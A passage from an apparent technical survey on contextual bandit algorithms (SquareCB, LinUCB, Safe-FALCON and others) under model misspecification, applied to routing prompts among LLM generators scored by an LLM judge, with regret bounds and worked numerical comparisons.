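The first bracket is the expected loss under the learner's own predictions. Each generator whose prediction is g below the best adds g/(K + γg), which is less than 1/γ, so this bracket is at most (K − 1)/γ.

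The final bracket contains the prediction errors. Applying the inequality ab ≤ γa²/4 + b²/γ to each error shows that the bracket is at most

(γ/4) Σ_k p_ke_k² + (1/p_{k*} − 1)/γ.

The danger is that the learner underrates the best generator and rarely chooses it, which makes 1/p_{k*} large. But inverse-gap weighting sets 1/p_{k*} = K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷ_{k*}) when k* is not the predicted best. Dividing by γ turns the large part into exactly ŷ_b − ŷ_{k*}, which the middle bracket subtracts. (If k* is the predicted best, 1/p_{k*} is at most K and there is nothing to cancel.) The result is the inequality at the centre of Foster and Rakhlin's analysis:

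expected loss ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) Σ_k p_k( ŷ_k − f_k(x) )².

This inequality does not assume a linear model, and it holds for any expected scores and any predictions. Misspecification enters only when the squared errors are added up over all rounds. The best linear formula has a squared error of at most ε² in each round, and the noise cancels on average, so the regression method's total is at most Reg_Sq + ε²T in expectation. Therefore

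expected judge regret ≤ 2KT/γ + (γ/4)( Reg_Sq + ε²T ).

The best choice is γ = √( 8KT/(Reg_Sq + ε²T) ), which gives a bound of at most

√(2KT·Reg_Sq) + ε√(2K)·T.

With separate linear models, this bound is of order K√(dT) + ε√K·T, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and Rakhlin use a slightly different γ, and their theorem has larger constants, with a learning term of 2√(KT·Reg_Sq) and a misspecification term of 5ε√K·T.

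The proof only adds up squared errors, so it also works with the average misspecification ε_avg, as Foster and colleagues show. In the earlier example, where French requests for code are rare, this would cut the regret due to misspecification by more than half.

### Comparing √K with √d

The table compares the two guarantees in the running example. The LinUCB figures are for the version with the wider confidence bound.

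| | LinUCB, wider bound | SquareCB |
|---|---|---|
| Learning cost | d√(KT) = 128,000 | K√(dT) = 32,000 |
| Misspecification cost | ε√d·T = 160,000 | ε√K·T = 40,000 |
| Full bound, with constants and logarithms | 1,490,000 | 142,000 |
| Full bound per prompt | 1.49 | 0.14 |

Unlike the full LinUCB bound, the SquareCB bound is below the largest possible loss. The guarantees differ slightly, since the LinUCB bound holds with 95% probability and the SquareCB bound is for the average over repeated runs. A loss of 0.14 per prompt is still more than four times the 0.031 that routing could have gained in Taberner-Miller's test.

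SquareCB has smaller bounds than LinUCB on both costs whenever there are fewer generators than features. Here they are smaller by a factor of √(d/K) = 4. With 100 generators and separate weights, LinUCB's bounds are smaller, at 640,000 and 160,000 compared with 800,000 and 200,000 for SquareCB. For both algorithms, misspecification becomes a larger cost than learning after the same number of prompts, which is 640,000 in the running example.

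Foster and colleagues explain √K and √d as two cases of the same rule. They show that when each option has its own feature vector, the relevant quantity is the number of dimensions that the available options span in each round. Four vectors differ in at most three dimensions, however many features each has, while a very large set of options can span all d. Their version of SquareCB replaces inverse-gap weighting with probabilities from an optimization problem closely related to optimal design, and its regret depends on the average number of dimensions spanned per round.

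### Exploration that never stops

SquareCB also avoids the failure in which LinUCB never sends a document to generator A. With two generators and ε = 0.02, γ approaches 200 in a long run. If the predicted scores on a document are 0.47 for A and 0.60 for B, A still gets about one document in 28, and the scores for those documents correct the fitted line.

This protection keeps adding regret because the learner never stops exploring. With misspecification, γ never exceeds √(8K)/ε, or about 283 in the running example, whereas if ε were zero, γ would keep growing roughly like √T and exploration would fade away. For the predictions of 0.82, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.65, the learner would permanently send about 13% of such prompts to a generator other than the predicted best. If the predictions were right, this would add about 0.009 regret per prompt.

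Another algorithm can still lose less than LinUCB. In the earlier example with 64 kinds of prompt, LinUCB with the simpler correction kept sending about 24% of prompts to the worse generator and lost about 0.024 per prompt. SquareCB with γ = 200 would send about 4.5% to the worse generator and lose 0.0045 per prompt. Lattimore and colleagues' more precise correction for LinUCB does better than both on this problem.

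In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) simulate what can happen if γ keeps growing. They use FALCON+, which also uses inverse-gap weighting but refits its model at the end of each epoch on that epoch's data alone. The simulation has two arms and one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm 1's expected reward is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when x is above 0.5. Arm 2's expected reward is always 0.5.

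If the data come from random choices, the best line for arm 1 is −0.25 + 1.5x. This line reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5, exactly where it should, so it leads to the right choice everywhere. But once the algorithm uses this line to choose, it picks arm 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where the reward averages 1. These data badly skew the next fit, which leads to many mistakes. The mistakes supply more varied data, which restores the good line, and the cycle repeats. Over 50 simulations, the average regret per round fell at first and later rose again.

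### Is the factor of √K necessary?

With four generators, √K is only 2, so the question matters more for larger pools. The answer depends on how one measures misspecification and how prompts arrive.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the √K factor is necessary when the error is a root mean square over prompts and over the generators that a policy chooses. Their example has K equally common kinds of prompt, and generator k scores α on kind k and 0 on all others. The model's only feature is a constant, so a learner that uses only the model's features can't distinguish the kinds. Whatever it chooses, it scores α/K on average, while the best policy scores α. The gap is √(K − 1) times the root-mean-square error.

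If ε is the largest error, then ε = α/2 in the same example, because predicting α/2 for every generator is off by at most α/2. The loss is then 2ε(1 − 1/K), which is below 2ε for any number of generators, so the example does not show that √K is necessary under this definition of ε.

The example proves that some loss of order ε is unavoidable, because no algorithm can use differences between prompts that the features leave out. With four generators and ε = 0.02, that loss is 0.03 per prompt, or 30,000 over a million prompts. The misspecification term in SquareCB's bound, including its constant, is about 57,000. So for a router of this size, a better algorithm could reduce the worst-case loss from misspecification by less than a factor of two.

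For larger pools, work by Amortila and colleagues indicates that √K is avoidable if prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They replace least squares with disagreement-based regression, which compares each candidate model with every other one, using only examples where the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. It then picks the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. Because the comparison ignores small differences, many small improvements can no longer offset one large error.

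With enough data, the chosen model is within 4ε of the truth on almost all examples that can occur. A router could send its early prompts to random generators, fit such a model, and then choose the generator with the highest prediction for each later prompt. Its long-run loss would be at most about 8ε per prompt for any K, which is lower than SquareCB's ε√(2K) only with more than 32 generators. The random phase would also add regret of order T^{2/3}, more than SquareCB's √T. Comparing every pair of candidates is also impractical for a linear model with hundreds of weights.

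Amortila and colleagues also apply their regression method to online reinforcement learning, where it avoids the amplification under a condition called coverability. Routing among K generators with independently drawn prompts meets that condition, which suggests that the random phase isn't essential. None of these papers settles whether √K is necessary when prompts can arrive in any order and ε is the largest error.

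## What if the size of the error is unknown?

LinUCB with the wider confidence bound takes ε as an input, and SquareCB needs ε to set γ. For a black-box judge, ε is unknown, so the learner has to guess it or use a method that works without it.

### Guessing too low or too high

Suppose SquareCB sets γ for a guess ε′ when the true value is ε. In a long run, the misspecification part of its regret bound is then

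(ε√(2K)/2) × (ε′/ε + ε/ε′) per prompt.

A guess that is ten times too large or too small makes this about five times as large as it would be with the right guess. In shorter runs, the regret from learning can matter more than the guess. The table gives the full bound per prompt in the running example, where ε is 0.02.

| Guess | 1 million prompts | 100 million prompts | 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
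| 0 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Guessing that the error is zero adds almost no regret over a million prompts, because Reg_Sq is about 2,100 and ε²T is only 400. In longer runs it adds much more, because γ keeps growing and the learner explores less and less even though its prediction errors have stopped shrinking.

LinUCB is more sensitive to a low guess. In the earlier example with documents, the usual width was so small that the learner never tried generator A on a document. A guess of 0.005 would have widened it enough to fix this, but a guess of 0.001 would not have.

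*Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) simulates LinUCB with an error guess of zero on the two-arm problem that made FALCON+'s regret fall and then rise. LinUCB also comes close to the best lines after a few hundred rounds, then drifts away from them as its choices skew the data. If all the data came from the optimal policy, the fit would predict 1 for arm 1 everywhere. The learner would then always choose arm 1 and lose 0.5 on the half of rounds where arm 2 is better.

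One remedy is to send a fixed share of rounds to random arms and keep the fitted model close to the one those rounds support. The best share is of order K^{4/5}b^{2/5}, where b is the linear model's mean squared error, so this remedy also requires a guess at b. In the running example, the share is about 13% of all prompts if the constant is 1.

If the guess for ε is too high, LinUCB explores too much. In the earlier example with 64 kinds of prompt and two generators, LinUCB with the simpler correction and the right ε sent about 24% of prompts to the worse generator. With a guess of 0.2, it would send about 47%, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

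### Why doubling is not straightforward

Learners often handle an unknown number by doubling a guess. If the length of the run is unknown, for example, the learner can plan for 1,000 rounds, then for 2,000 when those are over, and so on. This works because the learner can detect when its guess was too low.

The learner may never detect that its guess of ε is too low. In the example with documents, the scores it receives match its model apart from noise, so it has no reason to double its guess, yet it loses 0.25 on every document. Foster and colleagues note that estimating either the largest or the average error seems impossible without knowing the expected scores. Repeated answers to a random sample of prompts can reveal the average error on the kinds of prompt in that sample, but not on new kinds that arrive later.

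*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the learner must find every option that is close to the best. It concludes that without an upper limit on the misspecification, the learner can do no better than one that ignores the features. But a learner in this problem has to be confident in its answer when it stops, while one that only needs low regret never has to establish how large the misspecification is.

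### Several learners under a master

Foster and colleagues run several learners, each with a different guess of the error's size, and compare their scores. The comparison can reveal the failure with documents, because a learner with a high guess tries generator A on them and scores about 0.85, while one with a low guess keeps scoring 0.60.

Their method builds on CORRAL, an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2017 for combining bandit algorithms. It uses a master algorithm, which is itself a bandit learner whose arms are the other learners:

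1. Start about log T copies of a SquareCB-type learner. Copy m uses the guess e^{−m}, so each guess is about 37% of the one before.
2. In each round, the master draws one copy at random from its current probabilities.
3. That copy chooses a generator, receives the score and updates its regression. The other copies learn nothing from the round.
4. The master uses the score to update its probabilities.

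For a million prompts there are 13 copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. The fourth copy's guess, 0.018, is the closest to the true value of 0.02. Unless ε is negligible, some copy's guess is within a factor of e, about 2.7, of the true value. By the formula above, that copy's regret due to misspecification is at most about 1.5 times what it would be with the right guess.

However, the master may pick the right copy too rarely. A new copy makes poor choices, so the master lowers its probability, and the copy then receives fewer scores and improves more slowly. Suppose the master picks a copy with probability 0.02 in every round, so the copy handles about 20,000 of a million prompts. Importance weighting counts each of those rounds 1/0.02 = 50 times. On average, this gives the loss the copy's choices would have caused over the whole run, but the weighted results vary more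 than results from a million separate rounds would. In the proof, the learning part of the copy's regret grows by a factor of √ρ, where ρ is the largest value of 1/probability so far. Here √ρ is about 7, and nothing in the copy itself limits how large √ρ can become.

The master's own guarantee cancels this factor. With M copies, the master's total loss exceeds that of copy m by at most

4√(2MT) + (2√M − √ρ)R, where R = 1.5√(KT·Reg_Sq),

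on average over repeated runs. The term −√ρR is negative regret. It means that the more the master has neglected a copy, the better the master must have done compared with that copy. The weighted regret of copy m, whose guess is ε′, is at most

√ρR + ( √K(ε′/ε + ε/ε′) + 2 )εT.

Adding the two bounds removes √ρR, leaving the regret from learning, with an extra factor that depends on M, and the best copy's regret from misspecification.

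This cancellation works because R does not contain ε. Setting R correctly for a master generally requires the best copy's regret in advance, which is usually unknown. Here the different guesses change only the part of the regret that importance weighting does not inflate.

When all generators share one list of weights, Foster and colleagues obtain regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to a logarithm in the first term, without knowing ε in advance. This answered a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. When each of the K generators has its own weights, the misspecification term is ε√K·T. In both cases, ε can be the average misspecification, and the prompts can arrive in any order that does not depend on the learner's choices.

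In the running example, the misspecification part of the master's bound is about 120,000 and the rest is about 1.02 million, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. SquareCB with a guess of zero has a bound of 142,000, and the master's bound falls below that of SquareCB only after about 400 million prompts. In a run of a million prompts, the master also has little to adapt to, because each copy limits its γ according to the loss from learning. With 13 copies, this limit is so low that 12 of them would use the same formula for γ, whatever their guesses.

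Running the copies takes little computation, because only the selected copy computes anything in a given round and the service still needs only one answer and one judgement per prompt. But the service has to store 13 sets of regressions.

### Comparing what the copies promise

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random master with a more transparent rule. Each copy i has a guess ε_i and a candidate regret bound, which after n rounds has the form C₁√n + C₂ε_i·n. The bound is valid only if ε_i is high enough.

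The rule always runs the copy with the smallest candidate bound, which keeps the copies' bounds roughly equal. Once the second term dominates, a copy with a guess of 0.02 gets about ten times as many rounds as one with a guess of 0.2.

The rule also removes copies whose regret bounds turn out to be false. Suppose one copy averages 0.80 and its bound allows an average regret of 0.03. If the bound is valid, the best policy averages at most 0.83. But if another copy averages 0.86, and noise cannot explain the difference, the first copy's bound must be false.

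This comparison requires prompts to be drawn at random, so that every copy gets the same mix. Pacchiano and colleagues also extend their method to arbitrary prompts in a related problem, where the number of features the learner needs is unknown. Any bandit algorithm with a regret bound of the right form can serve as a copy, including LinUCB with the wider confidence bound.

Not knowing the size of the error multiplies the whole regret bound by M, including the part proportional to T. Multiplying SquareCB's 142,000 by 13 gives more than 1.8 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in the running example. Using fewer copies with more widely spaced guesses would reduce this factor.

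### Returning to a safe policy

In a follow-up to their paper on LinUCB's drift, Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a single learner that watches its own scores for a fall. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, works as follows:

1. It divides the run into epochs, each about twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it fits a model to the previous epoch's scores and uses inverse-gap weighting to choose generators, with a larger γ each time.
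2. After each epoch, it subtracts a margin for noise from the epoch's average score. The highest result so far is a floor, since the best policy almost certainly scores at least that much.
3. At intervals within each epoch, it compares the total score so far with the floor multiplied by the number of rounds. It allows for noise and for the regret that a correct model would have had.
4. If the total is lower than this, it stops refitting. For the rest of the run, it chooses generators by the rule from the epoch that set the floor.

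In the early epochs, the error from having few scores is larger than the misspecification, so regret falls as it would if ε were zero. When the two errors are about equal, the learner's policy loses at most order ε√K per prompt, and its average score raises the floor. Later policies may be worse. If one fails the test, the learner returns to a policy with a high floor. If it passes, its scores have been high enough to keep regret within the same limit. With high probability, total regret is therefore at most order ε√K·T plus the usual regret from learning.

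Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this on the same two-arm problem. The algorithm detected the misspecification some time after its twelfth epoch, a few thousand rounds into the run. Regret per round then stayed constant, whereas it had risen again without the test.

Safe-FALCON needs only offline regression, which is fitting a model to a stored batch of data. Almost any standard fitting method works if its error on new data from the same source has a known limit. Foster and colleagues need an online method whose total error stays low for every possible sequence of data. Safe-FALCON also keeps one current model instead of 13, and it avoids the extra factor of √(log T) that a master adds to the regret from learning.

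The published test is not very sensitive, however. One version compares the average score in the current epoch with the floor, with an allowance for regret of 20.3√K times the square root of the model's estimation error. In the running example, that allowance is at least 0.24 per prompt even near the end of a million prompts, so the test would miss a loss of 0.05 per prompt. An operator could choose a smaller allowance by experiment, but the theorem would no longer apply.

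The test also assumes that prompts are random draws from a fixed distribution. If customers start sending harder prompts, or the judge becomes stricter, average scores fall for every generator. The test may then count the drop as an error in the linear model and stop the learning just when conditions have changed. The algorithm never resumes learning, even if the alarm was false. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest work on algorithms that keep experimenting after the model fails the test.

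### Testing for linearity first

In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh and colleagues decide at the start whether to use a linear model at all. Their setting is a fixed list of N options, each with d features:

1. Try d + 1 of the options k times each.
2. Fit a linear model to the first d, and compute a confidence interval for its prediction of the last one.
3. Compute a second confidence interval for the last option from its own k scores.
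4. If the intervals overlap, use OFUL for the rest of the run. If they do not, ignore the features and use an ordinary bandit algorithm.

Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order d√T if the rewards are linear and √(NT) if the test correctly rejects linearity. Neither bound contains an ε·T term. But the test can miss a deviation that affects only a few options, because it tries only d + 1 options. The guarantee therefore assumes a "non-sparse" deviation, meaning that a linear fit to almost any d options would mispredict another option's reward by at least some fixed amount.

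The number of trials also matters. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on Yahoo search ranking data, which they grouped into 500 options with 50 features. With k = 70, the test used 3,570 rounds and correctly rejected the linear model. With k = 10, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and the algorithm wrongly chose OFUL.

A failed test does not mean that ε is large. In the example with documents, suppose the learner treats the three kinds of prompt as three options for generator A. If it fits short and longer questions and tests on documents, the test fails by 0.38. If it fits short questions and documents and tests on longer questions, the difference is only 0.038. In both cases ε is 0.02.

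For a router, the test would also require a lot of data. With 64 features and noise of 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes roughly 1,000 scores for each of 65 prompts. For four generators, that is more than a quarter of a million answers to prompts that customers did not send. The fallback also works less well for a router than for a fixed list of options. A router that ignores the features learns which generator is best on average, but it loses whatever it could have gained by choosing based on the prompt. In Taberner-Miller's test, that gain was at most 0.031 per prompt.

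### Turning prompts into a fixed list of options

Phased elimination needs no ε when the set of options is fixed, because its rule for removing options depends only on the noise. *Contexts can be Cheap* extends this to random prompts by treating each possible list of weights θ as an option. Choosing θ means sending the next prompt to the generator that θ predicts to be best. If the model is linear, the expected score from choosing θ is linear in g(θ), the average features of the resulting choices. The values of g(θ) do not change from prompt to prompt, so phased elimination can use them as its fixed set of options. When the distribution of prompts is unknown, the learner estimates g from earlier prompts, which adds an error that shrinks over time.

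When ε is unknown, the regret is at most of order d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T with high probability. This bound has a smaller logarithmic factor in the learning term than the result of Foster and colleagues, but a larger one in the misspecification term. In the running example with a single list of 256 weights, the misspecification term is 4.4 per prompt, so the bound is useless at that scale.

More recent work has mainly changed the setting. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends the reduction to prompts that depend on earlier ones, including when ε is unknown. Its algorithm waits before using each score, so that the current prompt depends very little on the data used to make the current choice. If that dependence shrinks by 10% per round, the delay for a million prompts is about 140 rounds. But the version for an unknown distribution uses a grid of candidate weights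 spaced 1/T apart. For 256 weights and a million prompts, the grid would need more than 10^1,500 points, so a router could not run this version as written.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) also gives a version of phased elimination whose elimination rule does not use ε, and analyses it for errors that may grow with an option's distance from the best. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) allows the weights to change from round to round, but its learner is given ε.

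### Which assumptions fit a router?

The table compares the methods on what they require. The last column gives the number of learners each would maintain for a million prompts.

| Method | Prompts | Regression | Misspecification cost | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Any order | Online | ε√K·T | 13 |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Random draws | Depends on the copies | M times the best copy's | 13 |
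| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Safe-FALCON | Random draws | Offline | ε√K·T | 1 |
| *Misspecified Linear Bandits* | Fixed options, no prompts | Ridge | None if the test is right | 1 |
| *Contexts can be Cheap* | Random draws | Least squares | ε√d·T log T | 1 |

The first column of requirements matters most when a service's traffic changes. If customers who used to send only questions begin to send documents, the prompts are no longer random draws from one distribution, and only Foster and colleagues' guarantee, of these, still applies. That guarantee assumes that each generator's expected score on a given prompt stays the same, so a new version of the judge would invalidate it too.

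## When does a wrong linear model still lead to the best generator?

A linear formula can mispredict every score and still pick the best generator for every prompt. If two generators have expected scores of 0.80 and 0.60 and the formula predicts 0.76 and 0.64, both predictions are off by 0.04, but the formula still picks the better generator. The term ε√d·T in the regret bounds covers the worst case, where the errors fall where they do the most harm. Several papers prove much lower regret under conditions on where the errors fall, and an LLM judge's scores fit some of those conditions better than others.

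### Errors that are small beside the gap

If the best linear formula is off by at most ε, a learner that knows it loses at most 2ε on any prompt. When every generator is either tied for best or more than 2ε worse, that learner always picks a best one. With ε = 0.02, a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. A learner that has to estimate the formula can be off by about ε√d, where d is the number of features, so with 64 features it needs a gap of about 0.16.

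*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, turns this idea into a theorem. Let Δ be the smallest positive difference, over all the prompts that arrive, between the best expected score on a prompt and another generator's expected score on it. Ties are excluded because either choice is equally good. If ε is below a threshold of order Δ/√d, with high probability regret is at most of order d²/Δ, regardless of the number of prompts. For Δ = 0.16 and one shared list of 64 weights, d²/Δ is 25,600, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With separate weights for four generators, the same argument gives about 102,000. By comparison, ε√d·T is 160,000 over a million prompts and keeps growing with the number of prompts.

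LinUCB with the wider confidence bound cannot match this, because its multiplier contains ε√n, where n is the number of scores in the regression. The algorithm in this paper, DS-OFUL, stops n from growing. It chooses options as LinUCB does, but it adds a score to the regression only if the uncertainty u(x) was at least some threshold Γ, of order Δ/√d. The proof treats the two kinds of round separately:

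- Only about d/Γ² scores can pass the test, because each one multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + Γ². With Γ = 0.02, that is about 160,000 scores. The term ε√n then never exceeds about ε√d/Γ.
- In all other rounds u(x) is below Γ, so misspecification adds at most about ε√d to the width. With suitable constants, the loss is less than Δ. Since any loss above zero is at least Δ, the loss is zero.

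DS-OFUL requires Δ as an input to set Γ. SupLinUCB, the variant of LinUCB that Chu and colleagues analysed, requires neither Δ nor ε. It keeps several regressions, each with its own uncertainty threshold (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). For each prompt, it starts at the largest threshold. If some option's uncertainty is above the threshold, it tries that option. Otherwise it drops the options that look clearly worse and moves to the next threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that its regret is still of order d²/Δ, with larger constants.

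The constants in the theorem for DS-OFUL make its condition on ε very strict. With 64 features, noise of 0.1 and a gap of 0.16, ε must be below about 0.00005. Even with a gap of 1, the largest possible, it must be below 0.0004. The paper's lower bound is also far from covering the running example. Under this bound, regret grows like ΔT once ε exceeds 3Δ√(8 log N/(d − 1)), where N is the number of options, but only while there are fewer rounds than options. With a million options and ε = 0.02, the bound applies only to gaps below 0.005. For larger gaps, neither theorem determines how regret grows.

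Simulations suggest that the true threshold is much closer to Δ/√d than the constants imply. Zhang and colleagues used 100 options, 16 features, ε = 0.02 and a gap of 0.18, so Δ/√d was 0.045. Over 10,000 rounds, DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 lost 236 on average, with no loss in the last 1,000 rounds. Unmodified OFUL lost 405, with only about 5 of that in the last 1,000 rounds. That is 0.005 per round, well below ε√d = 0.08. The errors in this simulation had random signs, so they were unlikely to mislead the learner systematically. Choosing Γ poorly did more harm than misspecification, since Γ = 0.13 raised the average loss to 1,790.

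In a second experiment, on real data, the learner had to pick the cat from a pair of cat and dog photographs, using 512 features from an image model. The gap was 1, because a right choice earned 1 and a wrong one 0. SupLinUCB's regret stopped growing when ε was at most 0.1, but to get errors that small, Zhang and colleagues had to discard about 74% of the photographs. With ε = 0.5, which let them keep 83%, DS-OFUL did worse at every setting of Γ.

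An LLM judge's scores are unlikely to meet the gap condition, because a single prompt on which two generators differ by 0.001 makes Δ at most 0.001. A coarse scale turns near-ties into exact ties. If the generators and the judge are deterministic and the judge rounds to multiples of h, every positive gap is at least h. But rounding also creates errors of about h/2, so even ignoring constant factors, a gap of h meets the condition only if h ≥ (h/2)√d, which limits the model to four features.

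However, confusing two nearly tied generators adds little regret. The two best generators in Taberner-Miller's test differed by only 0.009 on average. If DS-OFUL sets Γ for a gap of 0.16, the argument about low-uncertainty rounds still rules out choosing a generator more than about 0.16 worse than the best, even if the algorithm confuses the top generators.

To estimate how common near-ties are, an operator can draw prompts at random and have every generator answer each one 13 times. With a noise variance of 0.01, the difference between two generators' average scores on a prompt has a standard error of about 0.04. One clear near-tie is enough to refute the condition, but finding none in the sample doesn't prove that there are none.

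### Errors that shrink near the best choice

Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, start from the observation that a model has to separate good options from bad ones and need not predict the bad ones accurately. Their condition, gap-adjusted misspecification, ties the permitted error to how bad an option is:

|f(a) − φ(a)·θ| ≤ ρ × (f* − f(a)) for every option a,

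where f* is the best expected reward and ρ is a number below 1. With ρ = 0.5, an option that is 0.2 worse than the best may have an error of 0.1. The best option must have no error at all. The linear model then always ranks the best option first, because its prediction for any other is at most f(a) + ρ(f* − f(a)), which is less than f*.

Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB, with a somewhat larger multiplier, has regret of order √T if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√log T). Errors widen the confidence set only when the learner picks bad options, which it does only while the set is wide, so the proof uses induction over rounds. The squared multiplier β² has to cover the noise plus about dρ² times the sum of the squared losses so far. Each loss is at most about 2βu, and the u² terms add up to at most about 2d log T, so the part due to misspecification is of order ρ²d² log T × β². If ρ is small enough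 that this part is less than half of β², doubling the allowance for noise covers both parts, which completes the induction.

With 64 features, noise of 0.1 and a million rounds, this condition requires ρ to be below about 0.0005, so the prediction for an option 0.2 worse than the best can be off by at most about 0.0001. The 2025 extension, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, replaces LinUCB with phased elimination and raises the limit on ρ to 1/(16√d), or about 0.008 in this example.

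*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* independently reaches a limit of the same order, and its proof shows why elimination does better. In each phase, misspecification shifts a prediction by at most 2√d times the largest error among the remaining options. Under the gap-adjusted condition, this shift is at most 2√d·ρ times the largest remaining gap, or 1/32 of that gap when ρ = 1/(64√d). The algorithm can therefore halve the largest gap in every phase without removing the best option, which also halves the bound on the errors. With uniform misspecification, the errors stay the same size as the gaps shrink, until the algorithm can no longer distinguish the remaining options.

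Liu and colleagues had conjectured that some algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* disproves this using the nearly perpendicular vectors from the worst-case lower bounds. It shows that regret can grow in proportion to T once ρ exceeds √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)). For a million rounds, this threshold is 0.39 with 768 features. With 64 features it is above 1, so the result doesn't rule out handling any ρ below 1. The construction also needs three million options for a million rounds.

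These theorems concern a fixed list of options. A router would need the condition to hold on every prompt, so the linear model would have to be exact for the best generator on each one. Saturated scores violate this requirement. In the earlier example of a generator whose scores level off at 1, the best straight line was wrong by 0.075 on the easiest prompts. Since no generator can have an expected score above 1, choosing this one there has zero loss, but the model's error is still positive, so no value of ρ is large enough. Rounding causes the same problem because it affects good answers as much as bad ones.

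The condition is more plausible when the errors are at the bottom of the judge's scale. A judge might give 0 to every empty answer, refusal or reply in the wrong language, and a linear formula will fit those zeros badly. But those errors are in the predicted scores of generators that should not get the prompt anyway.

Liu and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, which lets the linear model be wrong by the same constant for every option. It requires only that each predicted gap lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times the true gap. A router would benefit from allowing a different constant for each prompt, because a judge may mark all generators down equally on hard prompts, in a non-linear way. The theorem does not cover that case. If each generator has separate weights, this shared error may also affect their fitted weights differently when they have answered different prompts.

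To test the condition, an operator needs repeated answers from every generator to the same prompts. The operator can use half of the answers to estimate each generator's gap and the other half to estimate the linear model's error. If the same answers were used for both, a score that was high by chance would make a generator look both better and more underpredicted than it is. Under Liu and colleagues' original condition, the average error for every kind of prompt should approach zero as the gap does.

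### Models that rank correctly whatever the data

The learner can find the best option even when ε is larger than the gap. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two options whose rewards are 20 and 18. The model has a single weight θ, and the options' features are 3 and 1, so it predicts 3θ and θ. Whatever the value of θ, the model's largest error is at least 8.5, while the gap is 2. Without noise, any mix of observations gives an estimate of θ between 20/3 and 18, and any positive θ ranks the better option first.

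Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T if every weighted least-squares fit ranks the best option first. The same holds for a simpler method that picks a random option with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise follows its estimates. The condition is sufficient because the learner's choices affect a fit only through how often each option appears in the data. Whatever those frequencies are, the fit is a weighted average of the fits that pass exactly through d of the options, so checking those is enough. They also extend the result to contextual bandits.

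OFUL's failure in the earlier example with features 1 and 2 is the opposite case, in which every fit ranks the worse option first.

The example with documents falls between these extremes. A line fitted only to questions predicts 0.47 for generator A on documents, while a line fitted to documents and either kind of question predicts the correct 0.85. Generator B scores 0.60, which is between these predictions, so the ranking on documents depends on which prompts A has answered. If B scored 0.40, A would rank first in every fit, and the prediction error of 0.38 would not affect the choice.

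An operator can look for such cases by refitting each generator's model with some kinds of prompt left out, such as one language or one range of lengths. If the top-ranked generator changes on prompts where the true gap is large, the learner could get stuck there. There are too many ways to choose 64 prompts from a sample of 1,000 to check every exact fit. The ranking is most likely to stay the same when one generator is much better than the others, and least likely to among the strong generators that a router mainly has to choose between.

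### Errors confined to a few rounds

A judge may score normally for months and then give wrong scores for an afternoon. Bandit theorists call this corruption. The observed score in round t is the linear prediction plus noise plus an error c_t. The total corruption C is the sum of the absolute errors, Σ|c_t|. Regret is calculated from the scores without these errors. If a judge fails on 10,000 of a million rounds and no error exceeds 1 in absolute value, C is at most 10,000.

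Foster and colleagues point out that their guarantee for average misspecification covers this case. If C rounds are corrupted, the average misspecification is at most √(C/T), which is 0.1 here. The added regret is then of order √(CT) = 100,000, while algorithms built for corruption typically add regret of order C, or 10,000. These figures omit factors of the dimension, which can reverse the comparison.

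For linear contextual bandits, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieve regret of order d√T + dC when C is known. Their algorithm is LinUCB with a weighted regression, in which each score has weight

w = min(1, α/u(x)).

A score on an unfamiliar prompt has a large u(x) and could change the estimates a lot, so it gets a small weight. One corrupted score then adds at most α|c_t| to the multiplier, and all the corrupted scores together add at most αC. With α of order √d/C, that total is no more than the usual allowance for noise. Because of the small weights, the learner takes longer to learn from unfamiliar prompts, which accounts for the term dC.

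The table shows the added regret for a million rounds, d = 64 and K = 4, with errors of size 1. The last column assumes one shared list of weights.

| Failed rounds, C | √(CT) | Foster and colleagues, √K·√(CT) | He and colleagues, dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 6,400 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 63,200 | 64,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 640,000 |

The algorithm built for corruption has the smaller regret bound only up to about KT/d² failures, or roughly 1,000. With 10,000 failures and noise of 0.1, α would be about 0.0001. On a typical prompt, u(x) is still about 0.008 after a million scores, well above α, so the algorithm would give almost every score a small weight throughout the run.

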